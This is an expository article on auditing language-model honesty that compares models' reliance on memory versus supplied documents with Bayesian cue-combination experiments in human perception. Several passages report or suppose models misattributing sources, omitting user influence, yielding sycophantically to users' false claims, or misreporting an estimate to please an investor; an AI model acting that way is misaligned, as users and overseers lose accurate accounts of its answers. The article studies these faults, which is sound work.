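# Separating prior-driven from evidence-driven outputs when auditing model honesty

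## What the audit tries to tell apart

A language model's answers draw on both what it learned in training, which is stored in its parameters, and its context, which includes the question and anything supplied with it, such as a document, an image, search results or a remark by the user. Separating prior-driven from evidence-driven outputs means finding out how much each source contributed to an answer. This matters for honesty because a model can give a true answer and still mislead the user about what the answer is based on.

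Suppose a user uploads the 2017 annual report of a large listed manufacturer and asks a model for that year's revenue. The model correctly answers "$4.2 billion" and cites the page that gives this figure. But the model's training text probably included news stories and financial databases with the same figure, and perhaps even the report itself. The user would see the same answer whether the model took the number from the page or recalled it and then cited a page that agrees with it.

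A model may be answering from memory. Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, asked language models more than 197,000 questions about the revenue of US listed companies without supplying any document. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, came within 10% of the true figure for 54% of companies when asked about 2017, but for only 6% when asked about 1995.

When the model's memory and the document agree, a correct answer could have come from either, so checking accuracy doesn't show which one the model used, however many such questions the auditor asks. To distinguish them, the auditor replaces $4.2 billion with $4.7 billion wherever it occurs in the report and asks again. The model is following the report if it now answers $4.7 billion, but not if it still answers $4.2 billion.

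Du and Tang (2025), in *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets*, ran this test on real company filings. They took 99 questions about quantities such as assets, net income and profit margin, replaced every target value, and recomputed the ratios from the altered inputs. Six models gave the supplied value, with a valid citation, 99.7% of the time. The rate was still 99.5% in a harder version that included the original values as decoys, labelled as belonging to an earlier period, another unit or one segment of the company. The models saw short excerpts with the needed facts already picked out, so the result does not carry over to a 150-page filing. Without any excerpt, the models declined to answer every time, but the response format encouraged declining, so this does not show what they could have recalled.

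### Prior, evidence and posterior

A language model's prior is its preference among the possible answers before it sees the evidence, and comes mostly from training. The evidence is material in the context that bears on the answer. The posterior is the model's preference after it sees the evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the way the posterior should follow from the prior and the evidence.

The theorem is simplest in terms of odds. The odds between two answers are the probability of one divided by the probability of the other. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if one answer is true than if the other is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out, the two multiply:

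posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online tutorial, uses logarithms to base 2, so each doubling of the odds is one bit. Independent pieces of evidence then add up, and a given piece moves the log-odds by the same amount wherever they started.

In the manufacturer's case, let the two candidate answers be $4.2 billion and $4.7 billion, and ignore all others. Say that without the report the model finds the first four times as probable as the second, which is a prior of +2 bits. Say also that an annual report is 32 times as likely to print a figure when it is the true one as when the other is true. A clean report is then worth 5 bits in favour of whatever it prints. A barely legible scan might be worth only 1 bit. (All these numbers are invented for the illustration.)

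| What the model receives | Prior | Evidence | Posterior | Probability of $4.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | +2 | 0 | +2 | 80% |
| Original report | +2 | +5 | +7 | 99% |
| Edited report, clean | +2 | −5 | −3 | 11% |
| Edited report, barely legible | +2 | −1 | +1 | 67% |

The top two rows yield the same answer, so an auditor cannot tell from the answer alone whether the prior or the evidence produced it. In the third row, the edit makes the prior and the evidence favor different answers, so the output shows which is stronger. Psychologists have long studied human perception in the same way, by putting sight in conflict with touch or hearing.

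The table is not meant to describe what happens inside a model. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) use Bayes' theorem as a standard for judging whether a change of answer is warranted. They point out that the quantities the theorem requires are usually unknown in ordinary conversation.

### What would happen if the evidence changed

An answer is prior-driven when it would stay the same even if the auditor removed or changed the relevant evidence, and evidence-driven when it would change if the evidence changed. Both definitions concern how the model behaves when its input changes, so an auditor can apply them without a theory of the model's inner workings.

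Auditors need to take care when both the model's memory and a document support an answer. If the auditor takes the annual report away, the model may well go on answering $4.2 billion from memory. If the auditor instead edits the figure in the report, the answer changes to $4.7 billion. Removal makes the report look irrelevant, even though the edit shows that the answer follows it. Published tests differ in which method they use. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) uses removal. It counts information as influential only if the model gives the answer it supports when the information is present and rarely does so when it is absent, so information that merely reinforces an answer doesn't count. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) uses edits, and argues that deleting a passage withdraws support from every candidate answer at once without forcing a choice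 between them.

The two tests measure different things, and an auditor can report both results. For the manufacturer, the answer is evidence-driven, although memory would have been enough to produce it. The auditor cannot conclude that a model answered from memory just because it knew the answer. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models that Abbas and colleagues tested, could produce the values for 220 claims without any passages. After the edit, it followed the passage on 191 of them.

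Both labels are also matters of degree. In the last row of the table, the model still answers $4.2 billion, so anyone who saw only the answer would call it prior-driven, but the smudged scan has cut the odds from 4:1 to 2:1. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, therefore measure how far a context shifts the model's whole distribution over answers, whether or not the top answer changes. Their measure also works when context and prior agree, where counting changed answers shows nothing. In one model they studied closely, answers about well-known people and places tended to shift less than answers about obscure ones.

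The size of the edit also matters. Abbas and colleagues altered dates in retrieved passages. Among the cases they could decide, Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date 4.6% of the time when they moved it by two to five years and 16.3% of the time when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. We would expect roughly this if an absurd date counts as weaker evidence than a plausible one. The result also means that whether an output is "prior-driven" always depends on how the evidence was changed.

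### What counts as a fault

Neither source is dishonest in itself. If an annual report misprints $4.2 billion as $4.2 million, a model that answers from training better serves a user who wants to know what the company earned, but the misprint is the correct answer if the user asks what the report says. A model can also give both values. In about a quarter of the records in the same experiment, Qwen2.5-14B gave the value in the edited passage and the one it held from training, and objected that the passage looked wrong. The smaller Qwen models did this once in total.

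A wrong answer doesn't show that the model chose badly between its sources, either. Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the support available at the time, because a claim can be false despite credible evidence or true without any. If a model has no strong memory of the manufacturer's revenue and repeats a plausible misprint from an official filing, it has weighed its evidence properly.

An auditor may still find three separate faults, and a model can commit any one of them without the others.

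A model may give a source too much or too little weight. The clean edited report, for example, is worth 5 bits in favour of $4.7 billion. A model that multiplies this by 0.3 before adding it to the prior ends at +0.5 bits and still answers $4.2 billion, even though the page is perfectly legible. This multiplier is the integration weight, which is distinct from the strength of the evidence. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separated the two in models that received a text and an image supporting different answers. They found that a model can side with the text while giving the image more weight, if the text is the stronger evidence. How often a model sides with a source is therefore a poor measure of whether it gives that source too much weight.

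A model may also misstate the source of its answer. For example, it may recall the figure $4.2 billion but claim to have read it on page 38, or take a figure from the user and present it as its own. Zhou and colleagues instructed eleven frontier models to end each answer by naming the information it depended on. When a user's suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the eleven disclosed this in only 1–31% of cases. GPT-5.5 disclosed it in 55%, but it also credited the suggestion in 23% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference. A model that mentions everything it received avoids omitting real influences, but still wrongly credits information that didn't affect its answer.

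Finally, what a model says may differ from its own estimate. Suppose the model can see the original annual report, all the available support favours $4.2 billion, and the model's own estimate is also $4.2 billion. If it tells an investor $4.7 billion because the investor hopes for growth, it has weighed the support correctly but misreported its estimate.

This last fault is dishonesty in the strict sense, which is different from inaccuracy. A model's estimate is accurate if it matches the world, and its statement is honest if it matches that estimate. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) builds a test on this distinction. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) illustrates it with a referee whose paranoia leads him to believe there was a bribe. His call is false, but he makes it honestly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also distinguishes dishonesty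 from incompetence, and warns that honesty has no operational definition where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true.

The warning also applies to false accounts of sources. A model that cites page 38 for a remembered figure has made a false statement about how it got the figure. Whether it lied depends on whether it internally represented where the figure came from, which editing the report cannot show.

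### Confabulation and factual sycophancy

Confabulation is presenting a fabricated answer, or a fabricated account of where an answer came from, as if it had a basis. A fabricated answer is usually a case of unwarranted weight, in which the model has a weak prior, or none, but states an exact figure instead of saying that it does not know. Shah and colleagues found that a tenfold rise in a company's market value multiplied the odds that Llama-3-70B gave a correct revenue figure by about 2.7, and the odds that it gave a figure at least 10% off by about 1.2. Both can rise because the model more often gives a figure for larger companies. Some of the wrong figures may be distorted memories rather than inventions, and an error rate cannot distinguish the two.

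A model can answer correctly and still fabricate its account of where the answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), a paper on systems that retrieve documents before answering, calls this post-rationalisation and gives the example of a model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document because it agrees. In the four largest models that Abbas and colleagues tested, 89% to 100% of claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages. A reader therefore can't tell the two kinds of claim apart by whether they have a citation.

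Factual sycophancy is moving toward a user's false claim further than the claim warrants as evidence. Suppose the user supplies no report and says, "I'm fairly sure it was $4.7 billion." If such recollections are right often enough to be worth 1 bit, the model should become less confident but still answer $4.2 billion, at odds of two to one. A model that switches to $4.7 billion because it treats the remark as worth more than 2 bits gives it too much weight, but its answer looks the same as that of a model that keeps its estimate and tells the user what they want to hear. Shapira and colleagues tried to separate the two by telling four frontier models either that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions, which favours excessive weight over deliberate misreporting, at least for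 factual multiple-choice questions. Models often also give a false account of where their answer came from, since most models in Zhou and colleagues' experiment failed to disclose users' suggestions.

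## How perception experiments separate expectation from sensory evidence

When people judge a bar's height by eye, they combine what they see with how tall they expect such bars to be. Psychologists can't observe these two parts separately, just as an auditor can't when a model answers a question. The psychologists therefore calculate how an ideal observer would combine the two, vary one at a time, and check whether people's answers shift by the predicted amount.

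### The Gaussian rule

Let x be the quantity to estimate. Before looking, the observer has a prior in the shape of a bell curve (a Gaussian) with mean μ and standard deviation σₚ. The observer then takes a measurement m, whose errors also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation σₘ. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two curves, so their logarithms add. Apart from a constant, the log of the posterior is

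−(x − μ)² / 2σₚ² − (m − x)² / 2σₘ²

The best estimate is the x at which this sum peaks. Setting its derivative to zero gives

(x − μ) / σₚ² = (m − x) / σₘ²

Reliability is one divided by the variance, so write rₚ = 1/σₚ² and rₘ = 1/σₘ². Solving for x then gives

estimate = (rₚμ + rₘm) / (rₚ + rₘ)

The estimate is an average of the prior and the measurement, each weighted in proportion to its reliability. The reliabilities add, so the combined estimate is more precise than either source alone. The same formula combines two senses, with a second measurement in place of the prior. According to Landy, Banks and Knill's review, *Ideal-Observer Models of Cue Integration*, the formula requires that the errors be Gaussian and independent of each other, and that neither source be systematically off.

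If a prior has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and a measurement of 14 has a standard deviation of 1, their reliabilities (inverse variances) are 0.25 and 1. The measurement therefore gets 1/1.25, or 80%, of the weight, and the estimate is 13.2. If the measurement's standard deviation rises to 2, both reliabilities are 0.25, so the weights are equal and the estimate falls to 12, although the measurement is still 14.

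Perception researchers call these percentages cue weights. They are shares of a weighted average, and they differ from the integration weight on the log-odds scale, which is one for any calibrated observer. Suppose there are just two candidate values, 10 and 14. The prior favours 10 by 2.9 bits. The measurement favours 14 by 11.5 bits when its standard deviation is 1, and by 2.9 bits when it is 2. A calibrated observer adds the full amount in both cases, because the Bayes factor already reflects the measurement's reliability. A cue weight of 50% may therefore be correct for an unreliable measurement, and doesn't by itself show that the observer has undervalued the evidence.

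### Sight against touch

Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested the rule in 2002, in an experiment that Landy and colleagues use to explain the method. Four people judged the height of a raised bar about 55 mm tall. They saw it in a three-dimensional display, felt it between finger and thumb through a force-feedback device, or did both.

The experimenters measured each sense alone. People saw or felt two bars, one after the other, and picked the taller. The threshold was the difference in height at which they chose correctly 84% of the time. It was about 8.5% of the bar's height for touch, about 4% for sight with a clean display, and about 20% for sight with the noisiest display, where the experimenters had scattered the depths of the dots that made up the picture. Thresholds are proportional to standard deviations, so their squares can replace the variances in the rule. The rule then gives sight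 about 82% of the weight with the clean display and about 15% with the noisiest.

Next, in the cue-conflict test, people compared a bar whose seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 mm with an ordinary bar whose heights agreed. None of them noticed the conflicts. The height of the ordinary bar that seemed equally tall gives the perceived height of the conflicting bar. If someone sees 58 mm, feels 52 mm and matches the bar to one of 56.9 mm, sight has a weight of (56.9 − 52)/(58 − 52), or 82%. The observed weight of sight fell as the display got noisier and stayed close to the predictions. People were also more precise with both senses than with either one alone, by about the predicted amount. The noise level changed at random between trials, so they must have set the weights within each one-second presentation.

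The single-sense trials measure how reliable each sense is, the conflict trials measure how much weight the observer gives each one, and the added noise shows whether those weights change with reliability. Without the single-sense trials, a visual weight of 82% could come from a calibrated observer or from someone who trusts their eyes however noisy the display is. Ernst and Banks ran half of the single-sense trials before the conflict trials and half afterwards.

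Single-cue measurements can mislead if noise enters after the brain has combined the cues, when the person decides what to answer. Suppose two cues have standard deviations of 1 and 2, so the first should get 80% of the weight, and this later noise has a standard deviation of 2. The single-cue tests then yield variances of 5 and 8 instead of 1 and 4, so the experimenter predicts a weight of only 62% for the better cue, and a calibrated person would seem to overweight it. Landy and colleagues note that two studies of surface slant checked for this problem and found it negligible.

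Holding the other cue constant is also different from removing it, because a constant cue still adds noise. Bradshaw and Rogers (1996) measured how well people judged depth from one cue while the other kept indicating a flat surface. Judgments improved when both cues were informative, which they took as a sign that the cues interact in a special way. Landy and colleagues recalculated what plain averaging predicts for this design and found that it fitted the data reasonably well. An auditor who replaces a document with a blank one, instead of leaving it out, should expect a similar complication.

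The reliability of a sense may change when a second sense is also stimulated. In *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference*, a 2026 study of how people locate sights and sounds, Liu, Holland and colleagues found signs of greater sensory noise when both were present. Where that happens, an accurate measurement made with a single cue gives the wrong prediction for the combination.

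### A prior taught in the laboratory

Ernst and Banks's design cannot reveal a prior. If people expect bars to be short, this expectation lowers the perceived heights of the conflict bar and the comparison bar alike, so the match stays the same. Landy and colleagues explain that a prior is detectable only when the two things compared differ in reliability, because it has a larger effect on the less reliable one.

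Two years later, in *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning*, Körding and Wolpert avoided this problem by choosing the shape of a prior and teaching it to people. Ten people reached for a target without seeing their hand. A cursor represented the fingertip, but on every reach the computer shifted it sideways by a random amount. The shifts followed a bell curve centred 1 cm to the right, whose standard deviation was 0.5 cm. On some trials the cursor stayed hidden. On the others it appeared halfway through the reach for a tenth of a second, either as a clear dot or as a cloud of 25 dots with a standard deviation of 1 cm or 2 cm. People saw where they had ended up only on the trials with the clear dot. Each person made 2,000 reaches, and the analysis used the last 1,000.

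The trials with no feedback isolate the prior. On these, people pointed 0.97 cm to the left of the target on average, which almost exactly cancels the mean shift of 1 cm that they had learned to expect.

The other trials distinguish three accounts of how people use the feedback. Someone who trusts it fully will land on the target on average at every level of blur, with more scatter as the blur increases. Someone who has learned a fixed habit of correction can have learned it only from the clear trials, where the outcome was visible, and so will correct by the same proportion at every level of blur. Someone who follows the Gaussian rule will lean further towards the expected 1 cm as the blur increases. People showed this third pattern. Körding and Wolpert estimated from the responses that the noise in what people saw had standard deviations of 0.36, 0.67 and 0.8 cm for the three kinds of feedback.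 Under the Gaussian rule, the feedback then gets a weight of about 66%, 36% and 28%, so for a shift that looks like 2 cm, the estimates would be 1.66, 1.36 and 1.28 cm.

Six more people practised with a prior that had two peaks, 4 cm apart. Their corrections followed a curve instead of a straight line, as Bayes' theorem requires for such a prior, and the best-fitting distance between the peaks was 4.8 ± 0.8 cm. They had apparently learned something about the distribution's shape as well as its average.

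### When the answer is a category

Judgements of quantities such as heights and shifts allow compromise, so a person who sees 58 mm and feels 52 mm can settle on 56.9 mm. Most answers from language models are choices between distinct options, such as Paris or Berlin, with no answer halfway between them. Many everyday judgements are also like this, such as whether a drink is coffee or tea. In these cases, conflict between the sources changes how often each answer is given, and the point of balance is the strength of evidence at which both answers are equally likely.

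The best weights change too. What counts is how well a cue tells the categories apart, which depends on more than how precisely one can sense it. Bankieris, Bejjanki and Aslin, in *Sensory cue-combination in the context of newly learned categories*, give the example of coffee and black tea, which smell less alike than they look, so smell deserves more weight. For coffee and a latte it is the other way round. In the simplest case, with independent cues, a cue's weight is proportional to

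distance between the category averages / (sensory variance + variance within the categories)

Suppose the category averages lie 6 units apart in smell and 2 units apart in colour, and all the variances are 1. Smell gets a raw weight of 3 and colour gets 1, so smell has 75% of the total weight. If a cold then raises the sensory variance for smell to 4, smell's share falls to 55%. A rule based only on sensory noise would give smell 50% before the cold and 20% during it.

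Bankieris and colleagues tested this with two invented categories, "taygoo" and "dohkah", which differed in the pitch of a tone and the number of dots on a screen. Once people could sort the examples with 90% accuracy, they judged tones alone, dots alone, and pairs in which the tone and dots conflicted slightly. They gave the tone more weight than sensory noise alone would justify, and that weight was statistically indistinguishable from the one the category rule predicts. As the experimenters made the tones noisier, the weight also fell more slowly than sensory noise alone would predict. The experiment could test the rule directly because the experimenters had built the categories and knew their averages and spreads. Nobody knows these for categories learned over a lifetime, such as speech sounds.

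When both categories have equal spreads, the calculation amounts to adding each cue's contribution to the log-odds between the two answers. Researchers such as Barua and colleagues, who have since fitted cue-combination models to AI systems, can therefore treat a choice between named answers much like these judgements.

### What a curve cannot identify

In the Gaussian rule, the weight on the measurement is σₚ² / (σₚ² + σₘ²), which depends only on the ratio of the prior's standard deviation to the measurement's. The weight is 80% whether these are 2 and 1, 4 and 2, or 1 and 0.5. If an experimenter plots people's estimates against the true values, the slope of the line gives this ratio but not the individual standard deviations. The scatter of the responses could in principle determine them, since doubling both standard deviations doubles the scatter, but unsteady hand movements also add scatter.

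To separate the prior from the sensory noise, the experimenter has to know one of them independently. Ernst and Banks measured the noise. Körding and Wolpert set the prior and inferred the noise from the slope, but they acknowledged that this does not show that behaviour is optimal. The noise is hard to measure directly because even someone new to the task would bring an unknown prior to it.

A dispute over their figures shows how much this matters. Maloney and Zhang (2010), in *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action*, compared the inferred noise of 0.67 and 0.8 cm with the spread of the dots, 1 and 2 cm, and concluded that people had trusted the blurred feedback too much. But the centre of a cloud is easier to locate than any one dot. If the 25 dots were independent draws, someone who averaged them perfectly would be off by only 0.2 or 0.4 cm. Combining this error with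 the 0.36 cm of noise found with the clear dot gives 0.41 and 0.54 cm, and by that standard people trusted the feedback too little. Whether people seem to have trusted the feedback too much or too little therefore depends on how much information the analyst thinks they could have extracted from the display.

When there are only two possible answers, the consequences of errors are also hard to separate from expectations and sensory noise. Suppose a lookout must report whether a faint signal is present. The strength of what she senses averages 0 without a signal and 1 with one, and has a standard deviation of 1. If signals occur half the time and every correct report earns the same, she does best to report a signal whenever the strength exceeds 0.5. Maloney and Zhang consider what happens when a correct report of "present" earns only half as much. Her best cutoff then rises to 1.19. It would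 also rise to 1.19 if the rewards stayed equal but signals occurred only a third of the time. With equal rewards and twice the noise variance, odds of 1.4 to 1 against a signal would be enough to produce the same cutoff. We therefore can't tell from the cutoff alone whether she thinks signals are rare, has little to gain from reporting them, or senses them poorly.

### Shifted responses and shifted percepts

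People can change their answers without seeing anything differently. Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy demonstrated this in experiments that Maloney and Zhang review. People had 700 milliseconds to touch a green circle on a screen for a reward, but touching an overlapping red circle carried a penalty. They aimed away from the red circle, close to the point that would earn them the most given how inaccurate their movements were, and showed no sign of gradual learning once the penalties began. This shift in aim gives no reason to think that they saw the green circle in a different place.

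The payoffs in that task were visible. Without such a clue, the two kinds of shift are hard to separate. Suppose a listener answers "right" too often when a sound comes from straight ahead. She may hear sounds as further to the right than they are, which is a perceptual bias, or she may expect "right" to be the correct answer more often, which is a category bias. Both shift the curve of her answers sideways by the same amount. In *Inferring sources of suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, Shivkumar, Cappelloni and colleagues showed mathematically that data from the standard two-choice task cannot distinguish these biases. Such data also cannot distinguish noisy senses from a brain that computes only approximately with what it senses. The researchers could separate all four explanations with a richer task, in which people judged sounds while seeing things that gave no hint of the correct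 choice.

An auditor has the same difficulty in telling a model's revised estimate from a misreported one.

### The transfer test

A fitted prior may be only a parameter that makes a model fit one curve. Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, argue that near-optimal performance is a weak test of whether people combine a prior with evidence. They describe a process that also performs almost optimally but has little resemblance to Bayesian reasoning. With enough feedback, a learner could memorise the best response for each situation, as in a look-up table.

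Their remedy is to change only one component. If people have learned a prior and can judge how reliable the evidence is, they should be able to combine the old prior with a new kind of evidence immediately. Someone using a look-up table has no entry for the new combination and needs more feedback first. Körding and Wolpert's experiment already included a partial version of this test, since people adjusted to blurred feedback without ever seeing the outcome of a blurred trial.

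Later results are mixed. In *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020) asked people to find a hidden octopus from eight dots scattered around its position. White and black octopuses tended to hide in different places, one kind within a narrower range than the other. After three blocks of 300 trials, the experimenters introduced dots that were twice as widely scattered as any before. Someone who averages the dots perfectly should then reduce the weight on them from 47% to 18% for the octopus with the narrower range. In the first experiment, people gave the new dots no less weight than the moderately scattered ones they already knew. In the second, the experimenters told people that the two ranges differed, and people did give the new dots less weight, though still far more than was optimal. Kiryakova and colleagues also describe an earlier,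 simpler experiment by Sato and Kording, in which people did apply a learned prior to different evidence. Lin, Do and colleagues trained people on a similar task in *Are we really Bayesian?* and again found that the transfer fell short of optimal.

People can evidently reuse a prior, but how well they do it depends on how much they have to keep track of. If we estimate a weight for any observer, human or not, under one set of conditions, we can't assume it applies under others until it has predicted behaviour there.

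### When the sources disagree badly

Everything so far assumes that both sources are about the same thing. If a voice seems to come from slightly to the left of a moving mouth, it makes sense to average the two positions. If it seems to come from the other side of the room, someone else is probably speaking, and the average would be a spot where nobody is.

In the model of Körding and colleagues (2007), as Landy and colleagues recount, the observer works out how probable it is that a sight and a sound have a common cause before combining them. Suppose that a common cause and separate causes are equally likely beforehand, that each measurement has a standard deviation of 1, and that separate causes would be scattered independently with a standard deviation of 10. Judging by the gap alone, the probability of a common cause is 89% when the measurements are 1 unit apart, 16% at 4 units and about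 0.1% at 6. The estimate therefore shifts a long way when the conflict is moderate but hardly at all when it is huge. People likewise hear a sound as closer to a nearby flash than it is, which is the effect ventriloquists use, but a distant flash does not shift the sound in this way.

A source can also lose its influence because an assumption behind it has failed. People tend to read an ellipse as a circle seen at an angle, and they combine this cue with the depth they get from having two eyes. When the two cues indicate very different angles, the shape was most likely never a circle, so its outline is little help in judging the angle. With only two cues, however, it isn't always clear which one to drop. Some experiments on slant found that people always relied on depth from two eyes when the conflict was large, while Girshick and Banks (2009) found conditions in which people relied on surface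 texture instead.

Perception researchers prefer small conflicts between sources. Ernst and Banks never let the seen and felt heights differ by more than about 11%, and they warned that people might ignore one sense if the gap were larger. When the conflict is very large, the measured weight mixes how much someone trusts a source with whether they think it is relevant at all. This could also explain why the Qwen model kept its original date more often when Abbas and colleagues moved the date by more than a century.

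### Testing the optimal model against rivals

Critics of this research complain that too many studies fit only the optimal model and stop when it fits well. A good fit is weak evidence for that model if others would fit just as well, as they often would. In *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory*, Jones (2016) works through fourteen ways of using two cues and finds that many of them predict almost the same sensitivity. If someone's sensitivity, on the standard scale, is 2 with one cue and 1 with the other, the optimal rule predicts 2.24 with both cues, adding them with equal weight predicts 2.12, and ignoring the worse cue predicts 2. It takes a great many trials to distinguish these predictions. Measuring the weights as well, as Ernst and Banks did, is a much stricter test, since a person who ignores one cue gives the other a weight of 100%.

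The same objection applies to the assumed shapes of the prior and the noise. Most models assume bell-shaped priors and noise that is the same everywhere. When Liu and colleagues estimated both from the data, they found noise that grew towards the edge of the visual field before levelling off, and a prior with a narrow peak and broader tails. Models with these shapes fit people's judgements better than conventional models did.

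Landy and colleagues defend the optimal model as a starting point. To write it down, researchers have to specify the task and the available information, and when people depart from the model, the departure may reveal a cue that the experimenters overlooked or a goal they misunderstood. In one case Landy and colleagues discuss, people saw computer-drawn ridges as flatter than real ones, probably because the focus of their eyes indicated that the screen was flat. They also expect evolution to have made perception close to optimal in tasks that matter for survival. Only the first argument carries over to language models. Maloney and Zhang add that the optimal model can serve purely as a benchmark, without any claim that the brain computes anything like it.

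Studies should still test alternatives to the optimal rule, and some do. Allen and Goldreich (2026), in *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, had people judge the size of a disk held between thumb and index finger. The two cues were the distance between the fingers and how the disk's edge dented the skin. They compared the optimal rule with relying on the better cue alone and with taking a simple average, and the optimal rule described people's judgments better than either.

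## Measuring what the model answers without the evidence

Ernst and Banks could interpret their conflict trials because they had also measured each sense alone. An auditor needs a similar baseline for a model's memory. To get it, the auditor runs a closed-book test, asking the question without the document and recording which answer the model prefers and how strongly.

### Asking the bare question

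For the manufacturer, the auditor starts a new conversation, asks only "What was the company's revenue in 2017?" and compares the candidate answers, $4.2 billion and $4.7 billion. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions this way, with no system prompt (the standing instructions that usually precede a conversation) and no history carried over between questions. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, was zero. Output at that setting shows the model's most likely answer but not how much less likely the next one was, so it can't measure the strength of the prior.

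The auditor then repeats the measurement with paraphrases of the question. Suppose five wordings give priors of +3.1, +2.4, +2.0, +1.6 and +0.9 bits in favour of $4.2 billion. The mean is +2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.8. The auditor records both, because a document that shifts the odds by 1.5 bits toward $4.7 billion would change the answer only under the last wording.

Real models can vary far more than this. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. When they replaced the plain question with a sentence to complete, beginning "Of course, the capital of", the rate at which Qwen3-14B gave the memorised answer changed by 95 percentage points. This figure mixes the prior with the model's trust in the false statement, but it still shows that testing a single wording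 can establish little.

### Three readouts

An auditor can measure the strength of a model's preference for an answer using token probabilities, repeated samples, or a probability the model writes in its output. Here n(A) is the number of samples that give answer A, and p(A) is the probability the model writes for A.

| Readout | Prior for A over B, in bits | Access needed | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
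| Token likelihoods | score(A) − score(B) | Token probabilities for answers the auditor supplies | Favours familiar wording; shifts with the instruction |
| Repeated sampling | log₂[(n(A) + ½) / (n(B) + ½)] | Text output, ideally with control of temperature | Noisy; cannot measure rare answers |
| Stated probabilities | log₂[p(A) / p(B)] | Text output | Rounded and often overconfident |

For the token readout, the auditor supplies each answer and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to its tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Barua and colleagues then divide by the answer's length, L:

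score(A) = (1/L) × Σ log₂ P(token i of A, given the question and the earlier tokens of A)

Dividing by the number of tokens matters because every extra token lowers the total, which, as *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) explains, can favour short answers. But it also changes the scale. If both revenue figures are five tokens long and the model assigns $4.2 billion four times the probability of the other figure, the totals differ by 2 bits and the averages by only 0.4. For answers of equal length, the auditor should use the totals. Du and colleagues read only the first token to save computation, but they warn that this is noisy when two answers begin alike, as both figures do here with "$4".

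Token likelihoods also depend on phrasing. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that synonyms such as "computer" and "PC" split the probability of a single idea. One common correction subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question, but *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) found that normalisation can be ineffective or harmful. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained one model on an English corpus and another on its Spanish translation, so that both should know the same things. On school science questions, the English model scored 5.3 points higher when answers were scored by token likelihood. The subtraction only reduced the gap to 4.4 points, and averaging over tokens widened it to 8.0. When the models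 wrote out their answers, the gap disappeared. Janeiro and colleagues recommend scoring several paraphrases of every candidate answer and keeping each candidate's best score.

Sometimes neither candidate is in a form the model would write. Barua and colleagues found that, with Gemma3-4B, the median combined probability of the two candidates was about 3 in 100 million at the token where they diverged. Starting the model's reply with "The answer is" raised this to 60%. An auditor should check the combined probability before trusting the ratio, because a ratio of two tiny probabilities may depend more on capitalisation than on what the model believes.

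The prompt affects the probability a model assigns to an answer, even when the answer stays fixed. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had already given and measured their token probabilities in different contexts. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers. The answers' ranking by score also changed, so rescaling can't correct the difference. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the context reversed whether token probabilities or stated confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones.

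Repeated sampling avoids the problem of supplied wording if the auditor groups answers that mean the same thing. Its formula adds a half to each count to prevent division by zero. If 80 of 100 samples give $4.2 billion and 20 give $4.7 billion, the prior is about 2 bits, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.3 to 2.7. If all 100 give $4.2 billion, the formula returns 7.7 bits whether the true odds are a thousand to one or a million to one. The estimate also depends on temperature. When two answers differ in one token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles the log-odds, so odds of 4:1 become 16:1.

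The evidence on stated probabilities is mixed. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review that found them less reliable than token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. Smolin and Wilder (2026) report more favourable results in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked models for 16 judgements and decisions about each of 500 cases in three fields, including kidney disease screening, and tested whether a single underlying degree of belief could predict them all. For the most capable models it largely could, and stated probabilities measured it relatively well. Token probabilities can also be extreme. In *Depth or Description?* (2026), 94.7% of those read from a Gemma model were below 1% or above 99%.

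Asking the model how confident it is in a supplied alternative answer is riskier. When Kim and Kang did this, the stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones and was biased towards the model's own mistakes. Where token probabilities are available, it is best to use them and check them against samples. Whichever method they choose, auditors must keep the readout and the instruction the same after adding the document, or a change in method will look like an effect of the evidence.

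### Why an empty context is not neutral

Removing the document leaves the question, any answer options and the system prompt, all of which carry information. "How did revenue reach $4.2 billion?" contains the answer, and even "How far did revenue fall?" rules out growth. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) used this sensitivity to wording in models that read both images and text. They added a prefix to a statement to strengthen or weaken the model's expectation about what an image would show. With the image present, the answers of three models shifted in the predicted direction.

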